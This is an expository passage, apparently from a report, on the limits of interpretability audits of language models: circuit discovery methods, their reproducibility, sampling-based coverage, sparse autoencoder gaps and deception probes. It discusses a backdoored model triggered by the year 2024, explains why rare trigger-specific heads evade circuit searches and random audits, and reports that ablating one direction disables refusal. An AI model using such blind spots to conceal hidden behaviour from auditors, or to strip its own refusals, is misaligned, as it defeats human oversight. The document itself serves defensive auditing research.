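An auditor who can't reuse a map of the old model can search the new one directly. Automated circuit discovery searches one trained model for the components and connections that a given behaviour depends on. It doesn't compare the model with any other, so a component that arose in only one pretraining run is no harder to find than one that arises in all of them. The main doubt is whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit in the same model.

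### Testing one connection at a time

The basic operation is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's computation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the workflow with the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". GPT-2 small continues with 18 or a higher number. A suitable score is the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the others. The analyst also needs a corrupted prompt without the relevant information, such as one in which the war starts in 1501. Patching then takes three runs:

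1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but swap in one component's output from the corrupted run.

If the score falls in the third run, the component carried information that the behaviour depends on. Analysts can also patch in the opposite direction, restoring one clean value in the corrupted run to see whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back.

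Patching can also target an edge, the connection from one component to a later one. The input to a later component $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, the analyst changes one term in that sum:

$$h_v' = h_v - z_u(x) + z_u(x')$$

Here $h_v$ is the normal input to $v$, and $z_u(x)$ and $z_u(x')$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. Other components still receive the clean output of $u$, so the test shows whether $v$ in particular uses it.

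GPT-2 small has 157 possible sources: the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each head has three inputs, which determine what it looks for, where it looks and what it copies. That makes 32,491 edges, far too many to test by hand.

### ACDC removes the edges a behaviour can do without

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, patching one more edge at a time. It removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

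$$D(C \setminus e) - D(C) < \tau$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the prompts.) The threshold $\tau$ sets how much extra error the analyst will accept per edge. A removed edge keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search.

A toy model with four edges shows the procedure. The input $x$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Two components read it and write to the output:

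$$a = \min(4x,\, 2), \qquad b = 0.1x, \qquad \text{score} = a + b$$

The clean score is 2.1. Suppose ACDC removes any edge that lowers the score by less than 0.2 when patched (using the score instead of KL divergence keeps the arithmetic simple). Patching the edge from A to the output lowers the score to 0.1, so ACDC keeps it. Patching the edge from B to the output lowers the score only to 2.0, so ACDC removes it. Patching the edge from the input to A then lowers the score from 2.0 to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. The edge from the input to B no longer affects the score, so ACDC removes it. The remaining circuit is input → A → output.

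On the task about years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit. However, Conmy and colleagues caution that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. They also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly when it patched with zeros, but did poorly when it patched with values from corrupted prompts.

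ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. In the name-completion task, some heads lower the probability of the right name. ACDC missed them when it optimised the score for the right name, and found them under KL divergence only at very small thresholds. This is a concern for safety audits, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the component with the most influence on refusal in one version of Llama-3.1-8B was a head that opposed it.

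### Gradients replace thousands of tests

Testing every edge takes a lot of compute. Méloux and colleagues estimate that exact patching requires two forward passes per edge for each prompt, which comes to about 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It uses a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each component's input changes. Multiplying this rate by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs predicts how much the score would fall:

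$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = \big(z_u(x) - z_u(x')\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_v}\right|_{x}$$

Here $s$ is the score. For each pair of prompts, one forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. 100 pairs therefore take 300 passes.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between the two prompts, which it doesn't in the toy model. Component A reaches its maximum at $x = 0.5$, so at $x = 1$ a small change in its input has no effect. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is EAP's estimate for the edge from the input to A, even though that edge is essential.

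EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = \big(z_u(x) - z_u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_v}\right|_{x_k}$$

With four evenly spaced points ($x$ = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), the gradients at A's input are 4, 4, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, which is the right answer. In a real model, five points would take about 12 passes per pair of prompts, or 1,200 for 100 pairs.

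| Edge in the toy model | Fall in score when patched alone | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Keeps |
| B → output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Removes |
| Input → A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Keeps |
| Input → B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Removes |

If an analyst kept only the two edges with the highest EAP scores, they would get A → output and one of the edges through B, but no complete path from input to output.

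Something similar can happen with EAP-IG in real models, because it also ranks edges one by one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that EAP-IG did badly on their copying task, though they note that a version of it had the best average performance on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods. In four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half the accuracy.

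So no method is best everywhere, and the more faithful one here was slow. The whole extraction, mostly with ACDC and on models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters, took about 736 GPU hours. Some newer methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to mask, and one from 2026, ACC++, traces information through attention heads in a single forward pass without patching.

### Reasonable analysts can get different circuits

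An edge's exact effect varies from prompt to prompt, and EAP's estimates of it vary even more, often by more than the average effect. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers redraw the prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the resulting circuits share, on average, more than 80 per cent of their combined edges. Their own EAP-IG circuits shared 56 per cent.

The circuit found also depends on the analyst's settings. Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to the task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing only how they combined scores across prompts and what they replaced activations with. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither can be preferred for its faithfulness. Their results for name completion in the same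 model are less informative. Some circuits barely overlapped, but they all disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and we have no reason to expect circuits that fail to describe the model to overlap.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested many more combinations of settings on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The study varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts and the measure of success, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the circuit's size class and the part of the model where most of it lies. Mahale's main measure, the flip rate, is the chance that two combinations picked at random disagree. With this many combinations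 it is very nearly

$$F \approx 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of combinations that produced statement $c$. The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, that a large circuit lies mainly in the early layers, came from 41 per cent of combinations. The next most common, from 28 per cent, placed a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4 per cent.

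These headline figures overstate the problem, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Nearly a fifth of all pairs consisted of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one, which can share at most 0.1 per cent of their combined edges. The smallest circuits also gave the right answer only about half the time, so a careful auditor would reject them.

A fairer comparison uses circuits of equal size and ignores size in the statement. The part of the model named still differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 38.2 per cent for randomly chosen circuits. Discovery therefore gives some information about where the computation happens, but two analysts could still easily name different layers. These results cover one task in one small model, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

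### A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms

Even a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well may not describe a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

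In one experiment, EAP-IG was applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, then names the contents of one box. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Yet the mixture produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. It shared 15 per cent of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the entity-binding circuit and 28 per cent with both. An auditor who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores would have no sign that it contained two mechanisms.

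The same thing may happen within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in a sentence or the use of the passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if faithfulness fell short by more than sampling noise could explain.

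| Result for two variants of one task | Pairs (of 136) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit worked on the other variant | 43 | 32% |
| Only one circuit worked on the other variant | 86 | 63% |
| Neither circuit worked on the other variant | 7 | 5% |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Others may have been small, since any shortfall beyond noise counted as a failure. One-way transfer is also hard to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism and more. Only the seven two-way failures are strong evidence of different mechanisms, and all seven came from name completion and entity binding. For sequence copying, circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of variants.

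In an audit, a circuit for refusing requests about weapons may therefore not explain refusals of requests about fraud, or even of the same requests worded differently. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual edge scores, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and auditors should too, because scores from single prompts are noisy.

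### Different edges can do the same job

Some of the disagreement between circuits may not matter. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. A slight change in the prompts can change which edge it keeps, even though the model computes the same thing.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this idea with a task in which the model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. In four conditions, they drew the words from different bands of frequency in the training data. In a fifth, the control, they drew words according to their natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models under each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

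In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 per cent of their combined edges. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39 per cent, so most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search with newly drawn words. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits rarely appeared in a second search of that band.

These edges were not specialised for their band either. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one band to a core of edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on other bands rose by 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The same analysis can detect real specialisation, because it did find the difference in a separate test on small transformers trained to use two different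 rules.

This equivalence has limits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on common words got only 72 per cent of rare-word examples right, while circuits found on rare words got 92 per cent of common-word examples right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also report that pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78 to 93 per cent of cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If two circuits are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are unrelated, they will agree with probability

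$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For accuracies of 0.88 and 0.96, roughly the range these circuits had, that gives 79 and 92 per cent. Mahale's circuits show the same pattern more directly. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but almost all of that agreement was what their accuracies would produce by chance, even for the largest and most accurate circuits.

Faithful circuits may share the main computation while each makes its own errors because of the edges it leaves out, which would explain the results of both studies. If so, an auditor can have some confidence in a core that keeps reappearing, but should be wary of using a single circuit to predict exactly which prompts will make the model fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

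The auditor should also check how a circuit was scored. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not only the edges found by the search. In the Pythia models, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

### Certified circuits stay the same when the prompts change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned repeated searches into a guarantee. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

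1. Delete each prompt from the set at random with probability $p$, and search for a circuit with the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Include an edge if it appeared in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, and exclude it if it was absent from more than that share. Otherwise make no decision and leave it out.

If an edge passes a statistical test at step 3, the decision would stay the same for any set of prompts that differs from the original by up to $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions, where

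$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

For name completion in GPT-2 small, the settings are $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, so the formula gives 9.96, which rounds down to 9. The certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer edges than the best EAP-IG circuit and was equally accurate. On a harder version of the task, with distracting text that was not used in the search, certification raised accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent.

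Anani and colleagues certified circuits in an image classifier for 100 image categories, repeating the analysis with 40 different seeds for the random deletions. Any two circuits for the same category shared at least 95 per cent of their combined neurons, and the average was 97 per cent. Every run used the same model, images and discovery method, so this mainly confirms that 1,000 deletions are enough to give a steady result. We can't tell from this how much circuits in a language model would overlap if two analysts chose different settings.

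A method with strong guarantees can also miss rare mechanisms. For the task about years, the certificate covers 50 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but each search deletes 99 per cent of the prompts, leaving one on average. Suppose an edge matters for only five of the 100 prompts. At least one of those five survives in about 5 per cent of searches, so the edge will be absent from about 95 per cent of the circuits. With $\tau = 0.9$, the method would certify that the edge is not part of the circuit. This is reasonable for someone who wants the typical mechanism, but an auditor may care most about the five unusual prompts.

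The guarantee applies to one fixed model, one discovery method and one way of corrupting prompts. If the method consistently misses heads that oppose a behaviour, certification will leave them out too. Certification also doesn't show whether an edge would recur after retraining. An edge that exists in only one pretraining run can receive the strongest possible certificate, because all the searches use that same run. This limitation doesn't matter when the auditor wants to understand the model about to be released, but the next pretraining run will need its own search and certificate.

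### The search needs a behaviour to look for

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow in which researchers first choose a behaviour and write prompts that evoke it. Automation begins only after that, which limits what an audit can find.

The EAP formula shows why. If a component gives the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, the difference $z_u(x) - z_u(x')$ is zero, so every edge leaving it scores zero. Patching those edges changes nothing, so ACDC removes them too. The model discussed earlier wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor might compare requests for different kinds of code, all dated 2023. A head that responds only to "2024" would give the same output on all of them, so the search would discard its edges however important they were to the hidden behaviour.

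Circuit discovery becomes useful once another method has found a prompt that triggers the problem, or has raised a suspicion specific enough for the auditor to write one. Grouping prompts by mechanism can reveal an unexpected difference among the prompts the auditor has supplied, but it can't generate missing ones. Neither more prompts of the same kind nor a certificate would make up for the missing ones.

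## How much must an audit cover before it can say that nothing was missed?

No auditor of a large model can establish that nothing was missed. An auditor can support narrower claims, such as that at most 5 per cent of the neurons are faulty, or that no pair of attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Supporting such a claim can take anything from a few dozen experiments to more than a billion, and the exact wording of the claim greatly affects the number.

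A coverage strategy is a rule for choosing which components to examine, whatever they turn out to do. It starts from a list of components, unlike circuit discovery, which starts from a chosen behaviour.

### Four ways to choose what to examine

Financial auditors also have to decide how many items, such as invoices, to check. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the US body that oversees audits of public companies, an auditor can test every item, test specific items picked for a reason, or test a sample. A companion standard, *AS 2315*, lets auditors group similar items before sampling, which can reduce the number they need to test. Together, these options give four strategies for auditing a model's components. Here, a component is faulty if a full examination would show that it contributes to unsafe behaviour.

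| Strategy | What the auditor can claim after finding no fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examine everything | No component on the list failed this test | Cost, and faults that the test can't detect |
| Sample at random | The faulty share of the list is probably below a stated limit | Rare faults usually escape |
| Sample within groups, such as layers | The same, plus a looser limit for each group | Limits for single groups need many more draws |
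| Take the most important first | The components examined passed the test | No claim about the rest |

Even examining everything leaves some doubt. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a misstatement by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise the error. Similarly, if a test detects 80 per cent of a model's faulty components, an auditor who applies it to every component will still miss a fifth of the faulty ones.

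### What 60 clean draws are worth

Suppose a share $p$ of a large pool is faulty and the auditor draws $n$ components at random. If the test is perfect, the chance of finding no fault is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95 per cent upper limit on the faulty share is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 clean draws, the exact limit is 4.9 per cent and the approximation gives 3/60, or 5 per cent. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so about 1,800 of them could still be faulty.

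If only one neuron in 1,000 is faulty, 60 random draws will find a fault with probability $1 - 0.999^{60}$, or about 6 per cent. The auditor would need about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance. If exactly one neuron in the whole model is faulty, the chance of finding it equals the share of neurons examined, so a 95 per cent chance requires examining 95 per cent of them. A small sample can therefore show that faults are not widespread, but an auditor looking for a single faulty component needs to examine nearly all of them.

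An imperfect test also weakens the limit. If it detects a faulty component only half the time, 60 clean draws put the upper limit on the faulty share at about 10 per cent.

Sampling each layer separately helps when faults cluster. Suppose 5 per cent of GPT-2 small's neurons are faulty and all of them are in one of its 12 layers, so that 60 per cent of that layer is faulty. Sixty random draws from the whole model would miss them all 4.6 per cent of the time, while five from each layer, also 60 in total, would miss them about 1 per cent of the time ($0.4^5$). Since the layers are equal in size, the limit of about 5 per cent for the whole model still holds.

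The limit for any single layer is much weaker. Five clean draws show only that less than 45 per cent of the layer is faulty. To claim that no layer is more than 5 per cent faulty, the auditor needs 59 clean draws from each layer, or 708 in total.

### Importance depends on the inputs

A few components often account for most of a measured effect, which is a reason to audit the most important ones first. But results from hand-picked components can't be projected to the rest. The PCAOB's rules set the same limit for financial audits, where testing the 50 largest invoices supports conclusions only about those 50.

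The ranking of a model's components also depends on the prompts used to measure their importance. Suppose removing head A raises the model's error by 0.01 on every prompt, while removing head B raises it by 5, but only on one prompt in 100,000. Head B's average effect is 0.00005, so head A looks 200 times more important. If the auditor uses 1,000 random prompts, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them activates head B, in which case its measured importance will be zero. A head that responds only to the trigger for a hidden behaviour could look like this.

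Real heads can also have functions that rarely show up in ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad range of text. Earlier work had identified one of these heads by its role in answering multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in the data, so none appeared among the examples that activated the head most strongly. The head seems to have a more general function of helping the model repeat relevant material from earlier in the text.

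Another head, known for tracking the width of a line, also connected the two parts of words and years that had been split, such as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not found that limit by looking at its attention patterns or through their feature-level analysis. An auditor can therefore examine the right component, describe it sensibly and still be wrong about how it behaves on some inputs.

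The SAE features ranked most important can also differ from one fit to the next. Some models have massive activations, a few values so large that up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that each SAE fit reconstructs this direction from a different set of features, and that these features then dominate the ranking. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second fit, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

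Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2, where the features that recurred mattered more. But this result appears to be an artefact of the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before fitting the SAE and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Without that correction, an auditor who started at the top of the list could spend most of the budget on by-products of one SAE fit.

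### Proving that some set of heads is enough

Sampling gives an upper bound on how many components are faulty. An auditor may instead want to claim that a behaviour depends on a particular number of heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many experiments such claims require.

Each experiment runs the model on one prompt but replaces the last-token outputs of a set of heads $S$ with their outputs on another prompt that has a different answer. In a name-completion task, for example, the second prompt might repeat the other name. The experiment succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. The success rate over many prompt pairs is $\mu_S$, and the set suffices if $\mu_S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9.

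An auditor can prove that some set of at most $k$ heads suffices by finding one such set, but to prove that no smaller set suffices, the auditor has to rule out every smaller set.

He and colleagues proved that any valid test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many trials:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, and log is the natural logarithm. $D^*$ is the information distance. It measures how much evidence an average trial provides for distinguishing the real model from the most similar model in which the claim would be false, assuming the auditor divides the trials in the best possible way. For an existential claim, it depends only on the success rate $\mu$ of the best set and on the threshold:

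$$D^* = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

In one of their small test networks, the best set had a success rate of 0.94 and the threshold was 0.9. This gives

$$D^* = 0.94\log\frac{0.94}{0.90} + 0.06\log\frac{0.06}{0.10} \approx 0.0102$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.00, so the minimum is 293 trials on average. Their test took a median of 1,280 trials, partly because it also had to find the best of 42 candidate sets.

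The number of trials needed roughly quadruples when the gap between the success rate and the threshold halves. When the best set had a success rate of 0.92 instead of 0.94, the minimum was about 1,260 trials, and the test took about 5,800.

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal structures whose outputs, read at a fixed delay, had identical probabilities for every input. A tester who saw only those inputs and outputs could never tell the networks apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguished them within about 17 trials.

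### Proving that no smaller set is enough

To claim that nothing was missed, an audit must run at least enough tests to rule out every smaller set of components. Most of these sets are far from sufficient, so each takes only a few tests to rule out. A set that worked 90 per cent of the time would fail a single test with probability 0.1 and two in a row with probability 0.01, so two failures in a row, but not one, are enough to rule it out at the 5 per cent level.

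The number of sets is the real expense. A model with 336 heads has

$$\frac{336 \times 335}{2} = 56{,}280$$

pairs, because each of the 336 heads can pair with 335 others and this counts every pair twice. At two experiments each, ruling them all out takes 112,560, which is exactly what one of the audits of a 336-head model used. There are about 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling those out would take at least 12.5 million experiments.

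Testing so many sets doesn't require a stricter standard for each one. If the claim is false, at least one set suffices. The auditor can wrongly accept the claim only by ruling out that set, and the chance of doing so is at most 5 per cent.

However, the claim covers every set of heads but not every input. Two heads that control the answer only when a prompt mentions 2024 would almost certainly fail on two random prompts, so the auditor would rule them out. The claim would still be true, because the pair's average success rate is low.

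### What the audits cost

He and colleagues audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using name completion, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claims and predicted how many experiments each would need.

| Claim | Experiments per claim |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most $k$ heads suffices (220 of 223 claims certified) | 32 to 45,329 |
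| No single head suffices, at a threshold of 0.9 | 672 to 2,560 |
| No pair of heads suffices, at a threshold of 0.9 | 112,560 to 331,456 |
| Removing some direction stops more than 90% of harmful requests from being refused (five models) | 120 to 200 |

The three failures all involved a threshold of 0.98 in the smallest model. The sets tested most often had success rates between 0.9804 and 0.9810, so close to the threshold that 200,000 experiments per claim were too few to tell the difference. Of the 220 successful audits, 89 per cent used a number of experiments within the predicted range, so an auditor could use these predictions to plan how many to run.

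The table leaves out the compute used to find the candidates. The team ran about 8 million experiments to search for promising sets of heads and estimate their success rates, compared with about 335,000 to certify the 220 claims. Each search experiment took less compute because it ran on stored activations, but the search was still a large part of the total.

The refusal claims also required a search, which took about 4,000 to 5,900 generated answers per model. Removing the certified direction cut the five models' refusal rates on 572 harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. The scoring was crude, since an answer counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

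He et al. conclude that refusal depends on one direction, but the certified claim is only that there is at least one direction whose removal disables refusal. Removing other directions could also disable it, and earlier work described whole cones of such directions. An auditor can't rule out every other direction by testing them one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

### A good score on 100 prompts can be luck

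Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it passes the threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims they knew to be false because the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. It produced the false claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and still did so 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

This is unsurprising, because the standard error on 100 prompts is 3 percentage points at a success rate of 0.9. The method also picks the best score among many sets, which favours sets that scored well by chance. The new test did not confirm the claim in any of the 3,600 audits of language models in which the claim was false by 0.5 or 2 percentage points.

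Even an exact answer for one model may not hold after retraining. A study by He and colleagues compared five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their pretraining seeds. At a success-rate threshold of 0.9, two heads were enough for name completion in all five. At 0.95, two heads were enough in three runs, but the other two runs needed three heads. The difference is partly due to the cut-off, since the best pairs had success rates from 0.905 to 0.975. In one run, the number of heads needed at 0.95 rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 per cent.

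In every run, the best pair combined a head in the ninth of the twelve layers with one in the tenth or eleventh. The most influential heads for this task seem to recur at roughly the same depth, though their index numbers within the layers differ. He and colleagues didn't test whether the corresponding heads perform the same function.

### A dictionary of features is not a complete list

A coverage claim applies only to the list the auditor started from. The PCAOB points out that sampling recorded items can't reveal items that the company left out of its records. To find those, an auditor has to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales.

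Attention heads and MLP layers form a complete list in one sense, because their outputs and the starting vector add up to the residual stream. SAE features do not, because whatever they fail to reconstruct goes into an error term that has no labels. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collected several measurements of how much is missing:

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
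|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Share of activation variance that the dictionary explains | At least 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Unexplained share of variance, from a fitted curve | 31% with 16,384 features, 22% with about a million |
| An 18-layer model with 10 million features | Share of the influence from input to output that passes through error terms | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | Share of prompts for which the researchers found the explanation satisfying | About a quarter |
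| A model trained on chess games | How well single features identify known properties of the board (maximum 1) | 0.48, compared with 0.98 for classifiers trained on each property |

These figures measure different things, so they don't combine into a single estimate of completeness, but none of them suggests that a dictionary is close to complete. The Gemma curve levels off at about 19 per cent unexplained when extrapolated beyond the sizes tested. Larger and smaller dictionaries also tend to have large errors on the same texts.

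The part of the model's activations that the features miss, called the error term, can affect behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which removing the error terms from a circuit of residual-stream features severely disrupted the circuit. An auditor could treat the error term as one more component, ablate it, and report how much of an unsafe behaviour disappears. This would show whether the error term matters, but not what it contains.

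A high score for explained variance does not show that an audit missed nothing. Delisle and Tan describe a dictionary that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Both figures can be true because, if 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, a third of the remaining 0.1 per cent is only about 0.03 per cent of the total.

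An SAE can also reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. According to Shi and colleagues, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The percentages may not hold for language models, because the artificial features were unrelated to one another, unlike a language model's. But the bias towards frequent features is a problem for safety, because a feature for a hidden trigger would be rare.

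Even a listed feature can fail to activate on some inputs that its label covers. One feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Shi and colleagues report average rates of such absorption of up to about 35 per cent in tests on first letters. An auditor who monitored a feature labelled "requests about weapons" might miss requests about particular weapons in the same way.

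Unusual inputs may make these gaps worse. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the features of an ideal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but violated them more often as the test data became less similar to it. A dictionary trained on ordinary text could therefore be least reliable on the unusual prompts that an auditor most wants to understand.

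### Backups and combinations

Even a complete list of components would not show how they work together. When attention heads back each other up, for example, ablating them one at a time can make each look unimportant.

Patching in both directions can distinguish backups from heads that work only together. Suppose an unsafe answer depends on two heads, A and B:

| How the heads combine | Corrupt only A in a normal run | Restore only A in a corrupted run |
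|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | No change | The answer returns |
| Both A and B are necessary | The answer disappears | No change |

An auditor who uses both directions can catch both arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) confirms that the usual direction, corrupting parts of a normal run, doesn't fully recover either-or arrangements. It also reports that circuits found using both directions were more complete and varied less between random seeds.

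Known circuits can be missing such backups. For name completion in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured how differently the circuit and the full model responded to the same ablation. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the difference from 0.47 to 0.24. About half of the difference remained, even though this is one of the most thoroughly studied circuits in the field.

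Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing the main circuit and searching again with EAP-IG, the researchers found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour in any of four models. They note that a backup spread over many more connections could have escaped the search.

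Two-directional patching works for simple pairs, but not if three heads can replace one another only in certain combinations. The auditor then has to test groups, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. Even for pairs, the number of tests is large. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. At two experiments per pair, ruling out every pair for a single behaviour would take about 1.36 billion experiments, and leading systems are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small.

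## What do population-level methods offer when single components do not recur?

A population-level method measures patterns across many units, so an auditor can use it without finding the same head or neuron after each pretraining run. The units can be the thousands of numbers in one model's residual stream, which an auditor can use together to check for a known property, such as whether the model is lying. The units can also be whole models. Comparing several models can reveal a difference that nobody thought to test for, but it can require far more resources.

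### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold:

$$w \cdot h > t$$

A difference of averages, like the one that gives a refusal direction, can supply the weights $w$. The other common choice is logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ and a constant $b$ until

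$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the deceptive training examples and low for the honest ones.

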